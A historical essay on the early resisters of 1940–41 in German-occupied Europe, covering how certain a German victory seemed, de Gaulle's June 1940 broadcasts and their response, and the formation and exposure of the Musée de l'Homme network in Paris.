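# The Early Resisters of 1940–41, Who Acted When German Victory Looked Certain

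## How certain did a German victory look in 1940 and 1941?

The early resisters of the Second World War were the few people in German-occupied Europe who acted against the occupation before the war visibly turned against Germany, generally between June 1940 and December 1941. Some answered General Charles de Gaulle's broadcast from London after the fall of France, some gathered around the Musée de l'Homme, an anthropological museum in Paris, and others typed and copied the first underground newspapers. In Norway, somewhat later, teachers and clergy refused the demands of a fascist government. Most of their neighbours did not resist, and the usual explanation is that the war looked lost. Whether it did, to whom and in which months, affects how we judge the people who acted, because the decision to defy Germany was different if its victory seemed almost certain than if it seemed likely to be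 contested.

### The defeats of April to June 1940

By the start of 1940, Germany had taken the Czech lands and divided Poland with the Soviet Union. Britain and France had declared war over Poland in September 1939 but had barely fought since. On 9 April 1940 German forces invaded Denmark and Norway. Denmark had a small army and no defensible frontier. The Norwegians sank the cruiser *Blücher* in the Oslo fjord and received some British, French and Polish help, but their king and most of his ministers left for Britain in June.

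On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and France together. The invasion of the Low Countries drew the British and French armies north, and the main German force broke through the thinly defended Ardennes on their flank. The Dutch surrendered after five days and the Belgians in under three weeks. The British army escaped from Dunkirk between 27 May and 4 June.

The historian Halik Kochanski writes in *Resistance* (2022) that no one expected France to fall, and that the nations Germany had already beaten had based their hopes of recovery on the certainty that it would not. In a telegram to President Roosevelt on 14 June 1940, the French premier, Paul Reynaud, reported that his army was cut into several parts, that generals were commanding battalions and that the Germans had just entered Paris.

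The French government could have left for North Africa and fought on from the empire. According to *Maxime Weygand*, a biography on the French state website Chemins de mémoire, General Weygand, the commander-in-chief, and Marshal Philippe Pétain, the hero of Verdun in the First World War, held that it must not leave French soil. Pétain replaced Reynaud as prime minister and on 17 June announced that he was seeking an armistice. Jean-Pierre Lévy, an artillery lieutenant who later joined the resistance, remembered relief among the soldiers and officers all around him.

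Under the armistice of 22 June, German troops held the north and the Atlantic coast, while a French government at Vichy ran the unoccupied south and, in theory, the civil administration of the whole country. France could keep an army of 100,000 men and had to pay the costs of its own occupation. At least 1.5 million French prisoners of war stayed in German camps, in effect as hostages.

### How Germany ruled

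Germany ruled the countries it occupied in different ways. In Poland it annexed the west and put the rest under a Nazi lawyer, Hans Frank, who spoke of the Poles as slaves of the Reich. The Germans closed every school above primary level and wanted Polish collaborators only at the lowest rank. Denmark was at the other extreme. The king kept his throne, the elected coalition stayed in office, and Germany dealt with the country through an ambassador.

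Germany might have treated Norway as it treated Denmark, but on the evening of the invasion Vidkun Quisling, leader of the small fascist party Nasjonal Samling (NS), announced on the radio that he was in charge. King Haakon would not negotiate while the Germans insisted on Quisling as prime minister. Hitler sent Josef Terboven to rule as Reichskommissar, or governor, and on 25 September 1940 Terboven declared the king deposed and banned every party except the NS.

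The Netherlands also had a Reichskommissar, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who promised to keep Dutch law as far as possible and governed through the country's senior civil servants. Belgium's military governor also worked through senior civil servants, while King Léopold stayed in his palace and considered himself a prisoner of war. France was unusual in having a government of its own that set out to remake the country. In July 1940 the French parliament voted the Third Republic out of existence. The new Vichy government then banned trade unions, and in October it passed its first law against Jews without German prompting. More than forty governments recognised the Vichy government, including the United States.

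These differences affected what people did, whatever they expected the war's outcome to be. Where the occupier left ordinary life roughly intact, people could choose to wait. Poles mostly could not, and Kochanski argues that they had to resist to survive. It is therefore hardest to explain why anyone in the west and north would fight a war that seemed lost.

### Resistance, refusal, accommodation, collaboration

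*Resistance* means deliberate, risky action against the occupier or its allies. On the night of 28–29 September 1941, a British bomber came down in shallow water off Saint-Efflam in Brittany. Two sisters, aged 15 and 17, helped the three airmen hide, and their mother brought food and hot tea. The Germans put up posters threatening helpers with death and offered about 10,000 francs for information. Over the next two weeks, a widow with ten children, a physiotherapist, farmers and a garage owner passed the airmen along as far as Nantes, where the Germans caught them in November. In July 1942, a German tribunal sentenced 28 people for this and related help to British soldiers. Ten of them died, three by beheading and seven in concentration camps.

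Claire Andrieu tells this story in *Revisiting the historiography of the Resistance* (2022) because historians disagree over whether to count such people as resisters. Olivier Wieviorka counts only organised groups and finds that resisters were an isolated minority. Andrieu and others reply that those groups could not have survived without help from the surrounding population. By Andrieu's account, most of the Saint-Efflam helpers improvised. Estimates of how many people resisted depend heavily on whether helpers like these are included.

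*Refusal* is open non-compliance with a specific demand. The Nederlandse Unie, a political movement founded in the Netherlands in July 1940, had 800,000 members by February 1941. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the occupation authorities asked the Unie to endorse a crusade against Bolshevism. It declined, saying that the Netherlands and the Soviet Union were now allies. The Germans suspended its journal and then censored it closely, and the movement no longer existed by the end of 1941.

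*Accommodation* means living and working under the occupier's rule without supporting it. The great majority of factory owners whose only orders were German took the contracts rather than close and lay off their workers. *Collaboration* means willingly helping the occupier, whether from conviction, for gain or for safety. In Belgium, Gérard Romsée, who ran the interior ministry, filled town halls with men from the Flemish nationalist and Rexist parties, both sympathetic to the Germans.

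People and organisations moved between these categories. A year before its refusal, the Nederlandse Unie had promised a loyal attitude towards the occupying power, and it later barred Jews from full membership. Most people fit none of the more dramatic labels and waited to see what would happen, a stance the French called *attentisme*.

### What informed people expected

The most quoted forecast of 1940 is that Britain would have "her neck wrung like a chicken" within three weeks of a French armistice. Winston Churchill attributed it to the French generals in a speech to the Canadian parliament in December 1941, but the evidence for it is second-hand. Richard Langworth's *Churchill's "Wrung Like a Chicken"* traces it to a letter from Reynaud to Pétain, which Churchill's private secretary described in his diary on 9 July 1940. Most historians credit Weygand, though it is unclear when he would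 have said it. Langworth also quotes a passage, sent to him by a reader, from a biography of the British officer Gerald Templer. In it, Templer recalled hearing nearly the same words in June 1940 from Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London. Churchill had made the phrase famous in the meantime, which may have influenced Templer's memory, but it is well attested that Kennedy thought Britain could not stand alone.

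Pétain's pessimism is better documented, because a report from the time records it. While Reynaud was still premier, S. M. Bruce, Australia's High Commissioner in London, cabled his prime minister, R. G. Menzies, that Pétain was ready for peace on almost any terms because he thought resistance hopeless. The British leadership was also divided. A review of John Lukacs's *Five Days in London* in The New York Review of Books recounts that in late May Churchill had yet to persuade his own War Cabinet that Britain should fight on.

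The clearest written statement that Germany could not be defeated comes from Hendrikus Colijn, who had been prime minister of five Dutch cabinets and led the country's orthodox Protestants. In his pamphlet *On the Border of Two Worlds*, published within days of France's defeat, he wrote that with France out of the fight, a German defeat could no longer be counted "within the bounds of possibility". *Colijn en de Duitsers*, by Bert Wartena, quotes the original Dutch. The day after the Dutch surrender, Colijn had already written in his newspaper that all resistance was out of the question, since a country that had failed to stop the Germans with an army could hardly do so without one, and that people should accept the occupation with dignity.

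Colijn expected Britain to withdraw into splendid isolation rather than fall, leaving Germany supreme on the Continent for a long time. For someone in Rotterdam or Lyon, either outcome meant that the Germans would stay. Colijn was not a Nazi. He rejected dictatorship and wanted the House of Orange back, so his forecast is better evidence than any Quisling's of what a conservative democrat honestly expected. A later study named after the pamphlet, *Op de grens van twee werelden*, dates it to early July 1940 and describes it as a call to accept the new masters and cooperate with them. The pamphlet angered some of his fellow politicians. Another former Dutch premier, Dirk Jan de Geer, went further. He had fled to London with the queen, decided that Germany had in effect won, and slipped away home during a stopover in Lisbon.

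Arthur Koestler, an anti-Nazi writer trapped in France, had good reason to hope Britain would refuse to give in, but he wrote that nothing in its recent conduct had led anyone to expect it. The Norwegian Otto Kaurin Nielsen remembered the mood at home as "Why the devil should we fight?" Trying to reach England seemed stupid to him, and people had families to look after.

It is harder to establish how far this certainty spread beyond politicians and writers. Some of the forecasts were also excuses, since Pétain's and de Geer's choices made sense only if the war was over. Others had different reasons for not acting. Admiral René Godfroy, who commanded the French squadron at Alexandria, made no prediction about the war. He explained that France still had a lawful government and that supporting a rival one would be rebellion.

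Some evidence also counts against the idea that Europe was convinced Germany had won. Kochanski describes the majority as holding back until it became clear who was going to win, which suggests that they were not yet sure of the result. An early agent of the Special Operations Executive, the British sabotage organisation, reported that the French were still hoping for an Allied victory but would like to see "something concrete besides retreating". Outright certainty seems to have been strongest among public figures in the summer of 1940. Among ordinary people, and later in the period, discouragement mixed with some hope was probably more common.

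### Who doubted, and why

Those who doubted that Germany would win had reasonable arguments. On 13 June 1940, the day before Paris fell, President Roosevelt promised Reynaud by telegram that he would redouble efforts to send American material. In the passage transcribed by the HyperWar Foundation, he added that the British and French fleets still commanded the Atlantic, and that every army eventually needs supplies from the outside world. His optimism should be discounted somewhat because he was trying to keep France in the war, but his reasoning had a precedent in the blockade of 1914–18, which had badly damaged Germany's war effort. De Gaulle argued similarly on 18 June, forecasting a world war that American industry could help to win.

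The memory of 1918 mattered most in Belgium. Germany had occupied nearly the whole country in the First World War and had still lost. *La Libre Belgique*, the secret newspaper of that occupation, resumed publication in July 1940.

An informed person could dispute the argument that British sea power would defeat Germany. Late in 1940, according to a State Department telegram, an informant told American diplomats that the British "fool themselves" if they believed the blockade was really hurting Germany, and that Germany had all the petrol it wanted. Germany had in fact secured Romania's oil by agreement in 1939, and it was still trading with the Soviet Union. Sea power could win only a long war, and in June 1940 nobody could be sure that the war would last.

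### How the outlook changed

| Date | Event | Outlook from occupied Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 1940 | France signs the armistice | The low point; Britain's survival in doubt |
| 3 July 1940 | The Royal Navy attacks the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir to keep it out of German hands | Britain means to fight on; many French people are outraged |
| July–October 1940 | The Royal Air Force holds off the Luftwaffe in the Battle of Britain | Britain may not lose; a long war likely |
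| October 1940 | Italy invades Greece and fails | The Axis can be beaten somewhere |
| April–May 1941 | Germany conquers Yugoslavia, mainland Greece and Crete | Darker again |
| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union | A second great enemy; communists join the resistance in force |
| 5 December 1941 | The Red Army counter-attacks outside Moscow | The quick victory in the east has failed |
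| 7–11 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; Germany declares war on the United States | American industry fully in the war |
| Winter 1942–43 | Allied victories at Stalingrad and in the Western Desert | German defeat becomes widely believable |

The Battle of Britain first made a German victory look less certain. "England could lose battles, but not the war," one Norwegian observer concluded. This fell short of expecting Germany to lose, and a stalemate would have left the occupation in place. The invasion of the Soviet Union did not immediately settle who would win, because the German armies advanced very fast in the summer of 1941. In late August General Milan Nedić offered to head a government in occupied Serbia, convinced that Germany had already won.

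December 1941 is a fair place to end the early period, though the date is a judgement. About a year later, at the time of Stalingrad and the desert victories, more people saw that German domination could end, according to Kochanski.

The largest Norwegian refusals came in early 1942, after Moscow and Pearl Harbor, when a German victory already looked less certain. Terboven made Quisling head of government that February, "in the changed circumstances of a protracted war", as Kochanski puts it, and teachers and clergy refused his programme in the months that followed. They ran serious risks, because Germany still held the Continent from Norway to Crete, but they could reasonably believe that it might lose. Someone copying an illegal newspaper in Paris in October 1940 had little reason to believe that beyond the Royal Air Force.

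## What did de Gaulle's June 1940 appeal argue, and who answered it?

Charles de Gaulle was 49 and little known to the French public when he flew from Bordeaux to London on the morning of 17 June 1940. He had been a temporary brigadier general for about two weeks and a junior war minister under Reynaud for less than that. Before the war he had written books on tank warfare that few people read. About three hours after de Gaulle took off, Pétain made his armistice broadcast. That afternoon de Gaulle saw Churchill and asked to speak on the BBC.

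### The argument of 18 June

De Gaulle wrote his text the next morning as a reply to Pétain, who had blamed the defeat on the enemy's greater numbers of men and weapons. In the manuscript, translated in Archives nationales' *The Appeal of 18 June 1940*, de Gaulle wrote that German tanks, aircraft and tactics had beaten France, far more than German numbers. He argued that factories could build tanks and aircraft, so the means that had defeated France could one day defeat Germany. France still had a large empire, and it could join with the British Empire, which held the seas, and draw on American industry as Britain did. He concluded that the fighting in France was one battle in a world war, and that losing it had not settled the war.

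De Gaulle forecast that Germany could be beaten, but gave no date beyond "one day". His forecast depended on Britain holding out, the still-neutral United States supplying the machines, and the French colonies staying in the war. A listener in June 1940 could reasonably doubt all three. The colonies soon looked much less likely to stay in the war, because between 25 and 27 June the senior French officials across the empire sided with Pétain's government. De Gaulle's reasoning also had a gap, because he blamed tactics as well as machines for the defeat, and American factories could not improve French generalship.

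De Gaulle then invited French officers and soldiers who were on British territory, or who could get there, to contact him, with or without their weapons. He also invited engineers and skilled arms workers. These were the people a war of machines would need. He gave no instructions to teachers or shopkeepers who were staying in France. Only the last line, that the flame of French resistance must not go out, could apply to them, and in June 1940 "resistance" most naturally meant continuing to fight. The manuscript does not use the word "honour", although the speech is remembered mainly as a call to it.

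### The second broadcast and the poster

On 22 June, the day France signed the armistice, de Gaulle said that honour, common sense and the national interest all required France to fight on. Chemins de mémoire's *Aux origines de la France Libre* has the text in English.

De Gaulle put honour first, arguing that France had promised its allies not to lay down its arms without their agreement and was bound by that promise whether or not the Allies were going to win. He said the exiled Polish, Norwegian, Belgian and Dutch governments had understood this. Under common sense, he repeated his forecast, this time with figures. Germany had won with 6,000 tanks and 5,000 aircraft, he said, and 20,000 of each would defeat it. He added that nobody could know whether the neutral countries would stay neutral or Germany's allies would stay loyal.

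De Gaulle appealed to the national interest by asking what, if the free countries won in the end, would become of a France that had submitted. A person could find this argument persuasive without being sure that Germany would lose. De Gaulle did not discuss what would happen to a France that fought on and lost. He also exaggerated the armistice terms, describing them as the total occupation of French territory when they left the south unoccupied.

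In his second talk, de Gaulle again called for soldiers and arms workers, but he also asked all French people who wanted to remain free to listen to him and follow him. A poster headed "To all French people" went up in London and other British cities in late July and early August. In it he accused the French government of giving in to panic and delivering the country into servitude. The poster also contains the sentence that most people now associate with the 18 June broadcast, although he did not say it that day: "France has lost a battle! But France hasn't lost the war!"

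### How the British Cabinet nearly stopped it

The War Cabinet met at 12.30 on 18 June without Churchill, who was finishing the "finest hour" speech he would give in the Commons that afternoon. De Gaulle's proposed broadcast was the eleventh item on the agenda, according to The National Archives' *Conclusion WM (40) 171* (1940). Neville Chamberlain, Lord Halifax and the other ministers present still had hopes of Pétain, particularly over the French fleet. The historian Laurent Douzou reports in Chemins de mémoire's *1940* that they opposed the broadcast as long as the government in Bordeaux might still act in the alliance's interests.

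Churchill then backed de Gaulle, and the ministers gave way. De Gaulle, who knew nothing of the dispute, recorded his talk at about six, and the BBC broadcast it at the end of the ten o'clock news. He had to soften the opening. The manuscript begins by accusing France's military leaders of forming a government and giving up the fight. On air, according to Douzou, he said that the government had asked the enemy for terms and had declared that the struggle should go on if the terms were not honourable. French schoolchildren therefore learn a slightly different text from the one the BBC broadcast.

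De Gaulle wanted to speak again the next day. According to the minutes in the Ministry of Information's *Policy Committee* (1940), the minister told his officials on 20 June that the Cabinet had agreed to the first talk "after some hesitation" and had refused a repeat because the French government appeared to be stiffening. De Gaulle's *War Memoirs* print an appeal dated 19 June that the BBC never broadcast. According to another account, the BBC retransmitted the first talk on the afternoon of the 19th, which is hard to reconcile with the minutes unless an announcer read the text. The British stopped expecting Pétain to change his mind only when France signed the armistice, and de Gaulle was back on the air that day.

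### Who heard it, and who remembered hearing it

Very few people in France heard the first broadcast. Around eight million civilians were on the roads, fleeing the German advance. Denis MacShane, a former British minister, wrote in the *Yorkshire Post* that the BBC then broadcast in French for only five minutes a day, so hardly anyone had the habit of tuning in (MacShane, 2010). The BBC did not keep a recording because Churchill's speech was the important one that day. A few French newspapers printed the text, but most ignored it or carried an interior ministry notice that the general was not speaking officially.

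Douzou writes that few people in France had heard de Gaulle's talk by the time the poster appeared, and that even fewer of the volunteers in England were familiar with it.

Many people nevertheless said later that they had heard it, and most of them were probably mistaken. They could easily have confused it with de Gaulle's talks on 22, 24 and 26 June. More people heard him on the 22nd, and the BBC recorded that talk, so later documentaries and classrooms have usually used that recording. The BBC's *Charles de Gaulle speech* says he repeated a similar speech on the 22nd because the first had not been recorded, but the second was quite different and the delay had more to do with British diplomacy. The poster added to the confusion because, according to the Musée de l'Armée, the copies printed in France and North Africa from the autumn of 1944 replaced the English translation at the foot of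 the London version with the words "18 juin 1940". Millions of French people then commemorated that date for decades.

Joseph Monjaret, a Breton of about 20, has one of the better claims to have heard the appeal. He put to sea in a small fishing boat with his younger brother on 19 June, and in 1946 he wrote an account of how he had joined. According to the Archives nationales' summary, he signed up immediately after hearing the appeal. By 1946 the date of 18 June was already famous, which may have influenced his account, but if he really left on the 19th, he cannot have confused the appeal with the second broadcast.

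Others set out to fight on without de Gaulle's prompting. Claude Bouchinet-Serreulles, a diplomat, sailed from Bordeaux for Casablanca on 21 June to continue the war from North Africa, reached England in early July and joined the Free French on 17 July. Jacques Bingen, an engineer who had escaped to Gibraltar, wrote on 6 July to offer his services to the British Empire. Inside France the first groups formed independently of London and had no regular contact with it until the autumn of 1941. The broadcast is better understood as telling people who had already decided to fight whom they could join, and where, than as persuading a nation.

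### How many joined

On 27 June de Gaulle told Churchill that 75 officers and 146 men had joined him. Few of those who came were well known. They included Vice-Admiral Émile Muselier, two generals, two members of parliament and the law professor René Cassin, along with junior officers and hundreds of people now forgotten. Several prominent intellectuals reached London around the same time but soon left for North America.

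| Date in 1940 | Free French strength | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 221 | Archives nationales |
| Mid-August | About 8,000, in Britain and elsewhere | Atkin |
| End of August | 3,200 in the navy, about 2,000 in the army, 300 in the air force | Archives nationales |
| November | 19,679 soldiers | *La France libre* |
| End of year | About 35,000 | Chemins de mémoire |

One August figure comes from the archives and the other from Nicholas Atkin's *The Forgotten French* (2003), a study of the French in wartime Britain. They differ, probably because one includes supporters abroad and the other only the organised forces. The November figure, from *La France libre* (2022), a chapter in a military history of France's war, covers only soldiers. Most of the growth after August came from the colonies, so the year-end totals are a poor measure of how people in Britain responded.

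One often-repeated estimate is that about 7,000 of the more than 100,000 French soldiers in Britain (around 7 per cent) joined de Gaulle, as did about 300 of the 10,000 French residents (around 3 per cent).

The figure for soldiers is misleading, because most of those 100,000 never had the choice. The Dunkirk evacuation brought out about 141,000 non-British Allied troops, nearly all of them French. Atkin shows that the British sent the great majority back to France to rebuild a front on the Seine and the Marne before de Gaulle made his appeal. About 45,000 were still in Britain towards the end of June. If all 7,000 recruits had come from those men, about 16 per cent would have joined. But many of the recruits were sailors, or had come from Norway, or had crossed from France on their own. The whole Free French army numbered only about 2,000 at the end of August, about 4 per cent of 45,000,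 so the true share of soldiers who joined was probably nearer to 4 per cent than to 16.

Atkin puts the French colony in Britain at about 12,000, after perhaps 18,000 others had gone home since the start of the war. Three hundred volunteers would be 2.5 per cent of the colony, but a higher share of the men who could have fought, since the colony included women, children and old people.

By the end of 1940, de Gaulle's supporters had begun to form committees around the world, which eventually numbered 56, with 334 local branches. According to the Ordre de la Libération, which de Gaulle founded that November to honour his followers, roughly a third of all the Free French enlisted in 1940, but very few people joined the resistance inside France that year.

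### Why most soldiers went home

The soldiers who remained in Britain in late June were tired and demoralised. Gwen Rennie, a nurse in the south of England, had 108 French and Moroccan soldiers on her ward after Dunkirk. She recorded that when the day came for them to go home, only two chose to join de Gaulle.

Their reasons were mostly ordinary. Lord Astor learned from his son, a marine at Portsmouth, that the younger French sailors worried about their families and their prospects of work and wanted to go back. In a letter of 30 June to the Admiralty, Astor reported that the men and petty officers were sounder than their officers, whose sense of discipline inclined them to obey the government in Bordeaux. He advised the British to settle the terms of service quickly, promise good pay and find "intelligent French ladies" to entertain the crews. The British government did not take his advice.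 It doubted whether French servicemen would be reliable and did little to win them over.

Pétain's standing mattered too, and he had told the country that its army had done its duty. De Gaulle had no mandate. Joining him meant taking the word of a junior general over that of the most respected soldier in France. Many men also blamed Britain for the defeat because they had watched the British army leave Dunkirk first.

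On 3 July a British attack at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, killed some 1,200 French sailors. The same day, British troops seized about 130 French ships in British ports, often early in the morning and at bayonet point. At Portsmouth the British let the captains of two French submarines choose between fighting on with Britain and going home. The captain of the *Orion* went home, while the captain of the *Ondine* and most of his crew chose to join de Gaulle. At Plymouth the crew of the *Surcouf* fought the boarding party, and two British officers and a Frenchman died.

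De Gaulle blamed Mers-el-Kébir for the poor response, and Atkin finds some truth in that. But Astor's letter shows that many sailors wanted to leave several days before the attack. At least 10,000 French servicemen spent part of that summer in British camps, and most of them chose repatriation.

### Sein and Chad

The best-known response came from Sein, a poor fishing island off the western tip of Brittany. In the last week of June, more than a hundred of its men crossed to England in their own boats, doing what de Gaulle had asked of those who could reach British territory. Unlike most French people, the islanders owned boats and knew how to sail them, but they had to leave their families behind. Bretons in general joined in unusually large numbers.

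On 26 August 1940 Chad's governor, Félix Éboué, a Black colonial administrator from French Guiana, and the local military commander declared for de Gaulle. Cameroon and Congo followed within days. Chad bordered British Nigeria, so its officials could join the Allied side without leaving their posts, and they brought the territory, its revenue and its garrison with them.

Chad's support in August mattered more to de Gaulle than the men of Sein did, because it backed up part of his argument. He had said on 18 June that France had a vast empire behind it, but until August almost none of the empire had agreed. Most of it still did not, and in September the authorities at Dakar, in Senegal, fired on a British and Free French expedition and drove it off. Each man from Sein decided for himself, but in Chad a few officials decided for a colony whose African inhabitants had no vote, so its population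 cannot be counted as resisters.

### What joining cost

The French government punished de Gaulle almost at once. *Bordeaux Government Repudiated*, a newspaper report of 25 June in Papers Past, says the government had stripped him of his rank. In early August a military court at Clermont-Ferrand sentenced him to death for treason and desertion, dismissed him from the army and confiscated his property. The court could not carry out the sentence because he was in London, but anyone who followed him now knew how Vichy would regard them.

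Being far from France did not always protect de Gaulle's supporters. Robert Seidner had lived in Central America for 39 years when he brought almost all of Guatemala's small community of French veterans over to de Gaulle. Vichy took away his French nationality in June 1941. Bingen wrote from Gibraltar that he had lost his money, his work and his country, and might never see his family again. Monjaret went back to France by parachute in January 1942 as a radio operator. The Gestapo arrested and tortured him in April 1943, and the Germans sent him to the Mauthausen concentration camp, which he survived.

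Going home was also dangerous. On 24 July a German torpedo boat sank the *Meknès*, which was taking some 1,200 French servicemen back to France, and about 400 of them died. Not everyone who went back had given up. Pierre Veydert, who was evacuated from Dunkirk, wanted to stay and fight from Britain, but his superiors ordered him to return. He joined a resistance network in Paris, and he too ended up in Mauthausen.

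## How did the Musée de l'Homme network form, work and fall?

Boris Vildé, a linguist, spent part of the summer of 1940 as a German prisoner of war and almost certainly did not hear de Gaulle's appeal. A few months later he was leading one of the first resistance groups in occupied Paris from his office at the Musée de l'Homme, an anthropology museum. The museum group and the circles that joined it helped fugitives leave the country, collected military information for Britain and published a newspaper called *Résistance*. By the end of April 1941 the Germans had arrested most of the leaders.

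### The museum and its staff

Paul Rivet, the museum's director, was a doctor in his sixties who had turned to anthropology after an expedition to Ecuador. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Museum Director Who Defied the Nazis*, he accepted that human races existed but rejected any ranking of them, which set him against German anthropology under Hitler. He visited Berlin in 1933 and was shocked by how few Germans objected to the new regime. In 1937 he helped found an anti-racist journal, and he hired exiled scholars from Germany and eastern Europe. Many of the people around him had therefore rejected Nazism well before 1940, though two of his recruits later helped the Germans.

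When German troops entered Paris on 14 June 1940, Rivet kept the museum open and posted a French translation of Rudyard Kipling's poem "If" on its doors. In July he wrote an open letter warning Pétain that "the country is not with you". He was probably wrong at the time, since Parliament had just given Pétain full powers by 569 votes to 80.

Accounts differ over who started the group. Place des enseignants, a French website for teachers, credits Rivet and his librarian, Yvonne Oddon, with starting it, and says it grew when the museum's younger men returned from the war. Oddon was in her late thirties, came from a Protestant family and had trained in the United States. Germaine Tillion, an ethnologist who later took over much of the work, credited Vildé. In a passage quoted in Grenard's *La vie quotidienne des résistants* (2017), she wrote that he had created, organised and directed everything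 out of "the nothingness of July 1940". But Tillion became close to the group only at the end of that year, so she did not see its first weeks.

Vildé was 32. He was born in St Petersburg, grew up in Estonia and reached Paris in the early 1930s with little more than a visiting card from the novelist André Gide, whom he had met in Berlin. He married the daughter of a Sorbonne historian, became a French citizen in 1936 and ran the museum's Arctic department. In the war he served in an anti-aircraft unit until the Germans wounded and captured him in the Jura. He escaped, and Rivet remembered him arriving at the museum during lunch on 5 July, thin, exhausted and leaning on a stick.

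Anatole Lewitsky, an expert on Siberian shamanism, came back about a month later. He was also Russian by birth and French by naturalisation, and Rivet had found him driving a taxi in Paris. He and Oddon were a couple.

Tillion helped spread a story that Vildé was a young Bolshevik who had taken refuge in France. The historian Anne Hogenhuis found no basis for it in his naturalisation file, family letters, or the German and French court records, which she went through for her 2009 book on him. Defrance (2010) explains in *Des savants dans la Résistance*, a review of the book, that both Vildé and Lewitsky were anti-communists and that the German authorities knew it. Neither was following a party line, and in 1940 the French Communist Party was still calling the war imperialist.

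### How the circles joined

*Le réseau du musée de l'Homme*, a short official history by the Ministère de la Défense, traces how the group grew through personal acquaintance. René Creston, a sociologist at the museum, was the first to join the three founders. He knew Albert Jubineau, a lawyer in an anti-German group at the Paris law courts, and Jubineau knew the founder of another such group. Vildé's father-in-law, a historian, put him in touch with another historian, Robert Fawtier. Sylvette Leleu's group in Béthune, in the north, and some local teachers joined at the end of the year. So did André Weil-Curiel, who had set up a circle of socialist lawyers with Jubineau and Léon-Maurice Nordmann.

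Agnès Humbert, an art historian in her mid-forties, brought in a circle of writers. She worked at the museum of folk art, in the same building as the Musée de l'Homme. *Éditorial* (2024), in the art history journal *Regards croisés*, describes her as a woman of the left who had never joined a party but wrote for the workers' press and belonged to several anti-fascist associations.

Unlike Vildé, Humbert heard de Gaulle, while she was a refugee in a village in central France. She wrote in her diary that he had given her back her hope, and that because of him she had decided "not to put an end to everything after all", as Massie quotes her in *Literary Review*. The entry is dated 20 June, but the BBC did not let de Gaulle speak that day, so she either wrote it late or heard someone read out his earlier talk.

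Back in Paris in August, Humbert went to see Jean Cassou, a writer and museum curator, and told him she would go mad if she did not do something. They agreed to form a group limited to ten friends, which they called the Free French of France. The members included Claude Aveline, a novelist, and Marcel Abraham, a former senior official in the education ministry. In the autumn they made contact with Vildé.

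Two retired colonels, Paul Hauet and Charles Dutheil de La Rochère, ran their own groups and cooperated with the museum. Tillion, who worked alongside them, later wrote of small autonomous units that "multiplied like microbes in tropical waters".

Historians have paid more attention to this looseness over time. Blumenson (1979), in *Le Réseau du Musée de l'Homme*, the French translation of *The Vildé Affair*, told the story as if it were one man's conspiracy. Blanc (2010), in *Au commencement de la Résistance*, placed the museum within the wider resistance that emerged across the occupied zone between the summer of 1940 and the German attack on the Soviet Union. He described the network as a cluster of separate groups linked by a few people who knew each other. The name "Musée de l'Homme network" came into use only after the war.

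For this reason nobody can say exactly how many people belonged to the network. Vildé once claimed that he could call on 12,000 men and a large stock of arms, which was certainly an exaggeration. Humbert kept a file for the newspaper with 400 names and addresses. The Germans eventually put 19 people on trial. A reasonable guess is that a few hundred people helped in some way, but most of them would have known only the friend who had asked them.

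### Escapes and intelligence

The network's first task was to get people out, and it tried to set up two routes to England, one through Brittany by boat and the other over the Spanish border, with stopping places in Bordeaux, Toulouse, Perpignan and the Dordogne. Each route needed safe houses and guides to take people across the demarcation line into the unoccupied south. Escaped French and British prisoners of war used the routes first, followed by anyone who felt in danger or wanted to reach London. Humbert and her elderly, ailing mother took in British and Polish airmen that autumn. Tillion and her mother supplied false papers to protect a Jewish family.

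The network's second task was gathering intelligence. It had no regular link to London, so it passed military information through diplomats at the American embassy and the Dutch legation. Its most valuable intelligence was a set of plans of the German submarine base at Saint-Nazaire, which Vildé's contacts had stolen.

Humbert had doubts about this part of the work. A First World War air force veteran could supply maps and other information, and she was at first delighted to act as go-between. Then she realised that bombs would fall on French people as a result, and she resolved to refuse. Soon afterwards she saw three French porters carrying the luggage of two German soldiers through the slush while the soldiers strolled along empty-handed. She changed her mind for good and wrote that the French would have to "kill like wild beasts, kill to survive". Miller, who quotes the entry at length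 in a popular history of the group, calls it brutal and pragmatic. The entry also shows that she had thought about who would be harmed by what she was doing.

### The newspaper

The group had been producing leaflets since August, using news from the BBC and from foreign papers that came through the American embassy. In September Cassou wrote one called *Vichy fait la guerre* ("Vichy wages war"), and the museum group ran off several thousand copies on an old duplicating machine in the basement. Rivet supplied paper and ink. Members left the leaflets in the Métro, in post offices and among the clothes in department stores. Humbert wrote "Vive le Général de Gaulle" on five-franc notes, reasoning that nobody would destroy money.

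The group next started a newspaper. They first meant to call it *Libération* but decided that this was premature. Oddon suggested *Résistance*, because she remembered that Protestant women imprisoned for their faith in the eighteenth century had carved *résister* into the stone of their prison.

Members wrote the articles in a friend's flat and later at the office of the publishers Albert and Robert Émile-Paul, where they posed as a literary society devoted to the novelist Alain-Fournier. Humbert typed the text. Five issues appeared:

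| Issue | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 December 1940 | Four pages: the founding editorial and war news |
| 2 | 30 December 1940 | Six pages: the text of de Gaulle's appeal and extracts from the illegal press |
| 3 | 31 January 1941 | Mostly the position of the United States |
| 4 | 1 March 1941 | Published after the first arrests at the museum |
| 5 | Mid-March 1941 | Written entirely by the journalist Pierre Brossolette |

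The first editorial, which Miller attributes to Vildé, opened by calling resistance the cry of everyone who refused to accept the disaster and wanted to do their duty. It advised readers to join with others who felt the same, so that their actions would be planned and useful. They should meet every day to pass on information that might help their leaders, encourage people who had lost hope, and keep watch on those who were betraying the country. It also told them to avoid the reckless and the talkative, and to be "neither boastful nor too trusting". The group, which signed itself the National Committee of Public Safety, offered to coordinate them.

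These instructions were demanding but possible for a reader in December 1940 to follow. Anyone could start with a few friends, and nobody needed a weapon, but the committee had no means of protecting people who followed the newspaper's advice.

### How the Germans caught them

The network's members were careless about secrecy. Humbert gave away Cassou's name to impress the friend who was to supply the maps, and noted in her diary that the catch was worth it. One woman dropped leaflets into housewives' shopping baskets at the market, and her friends only teased her. Humbert's circle almost always met at the same address and adopted code names only in February 1941, after an informer had got in. Security was slightly better at the museum, where a member who needed to speak to Oddon about resistance business would come into the library and ask for an English lesson.

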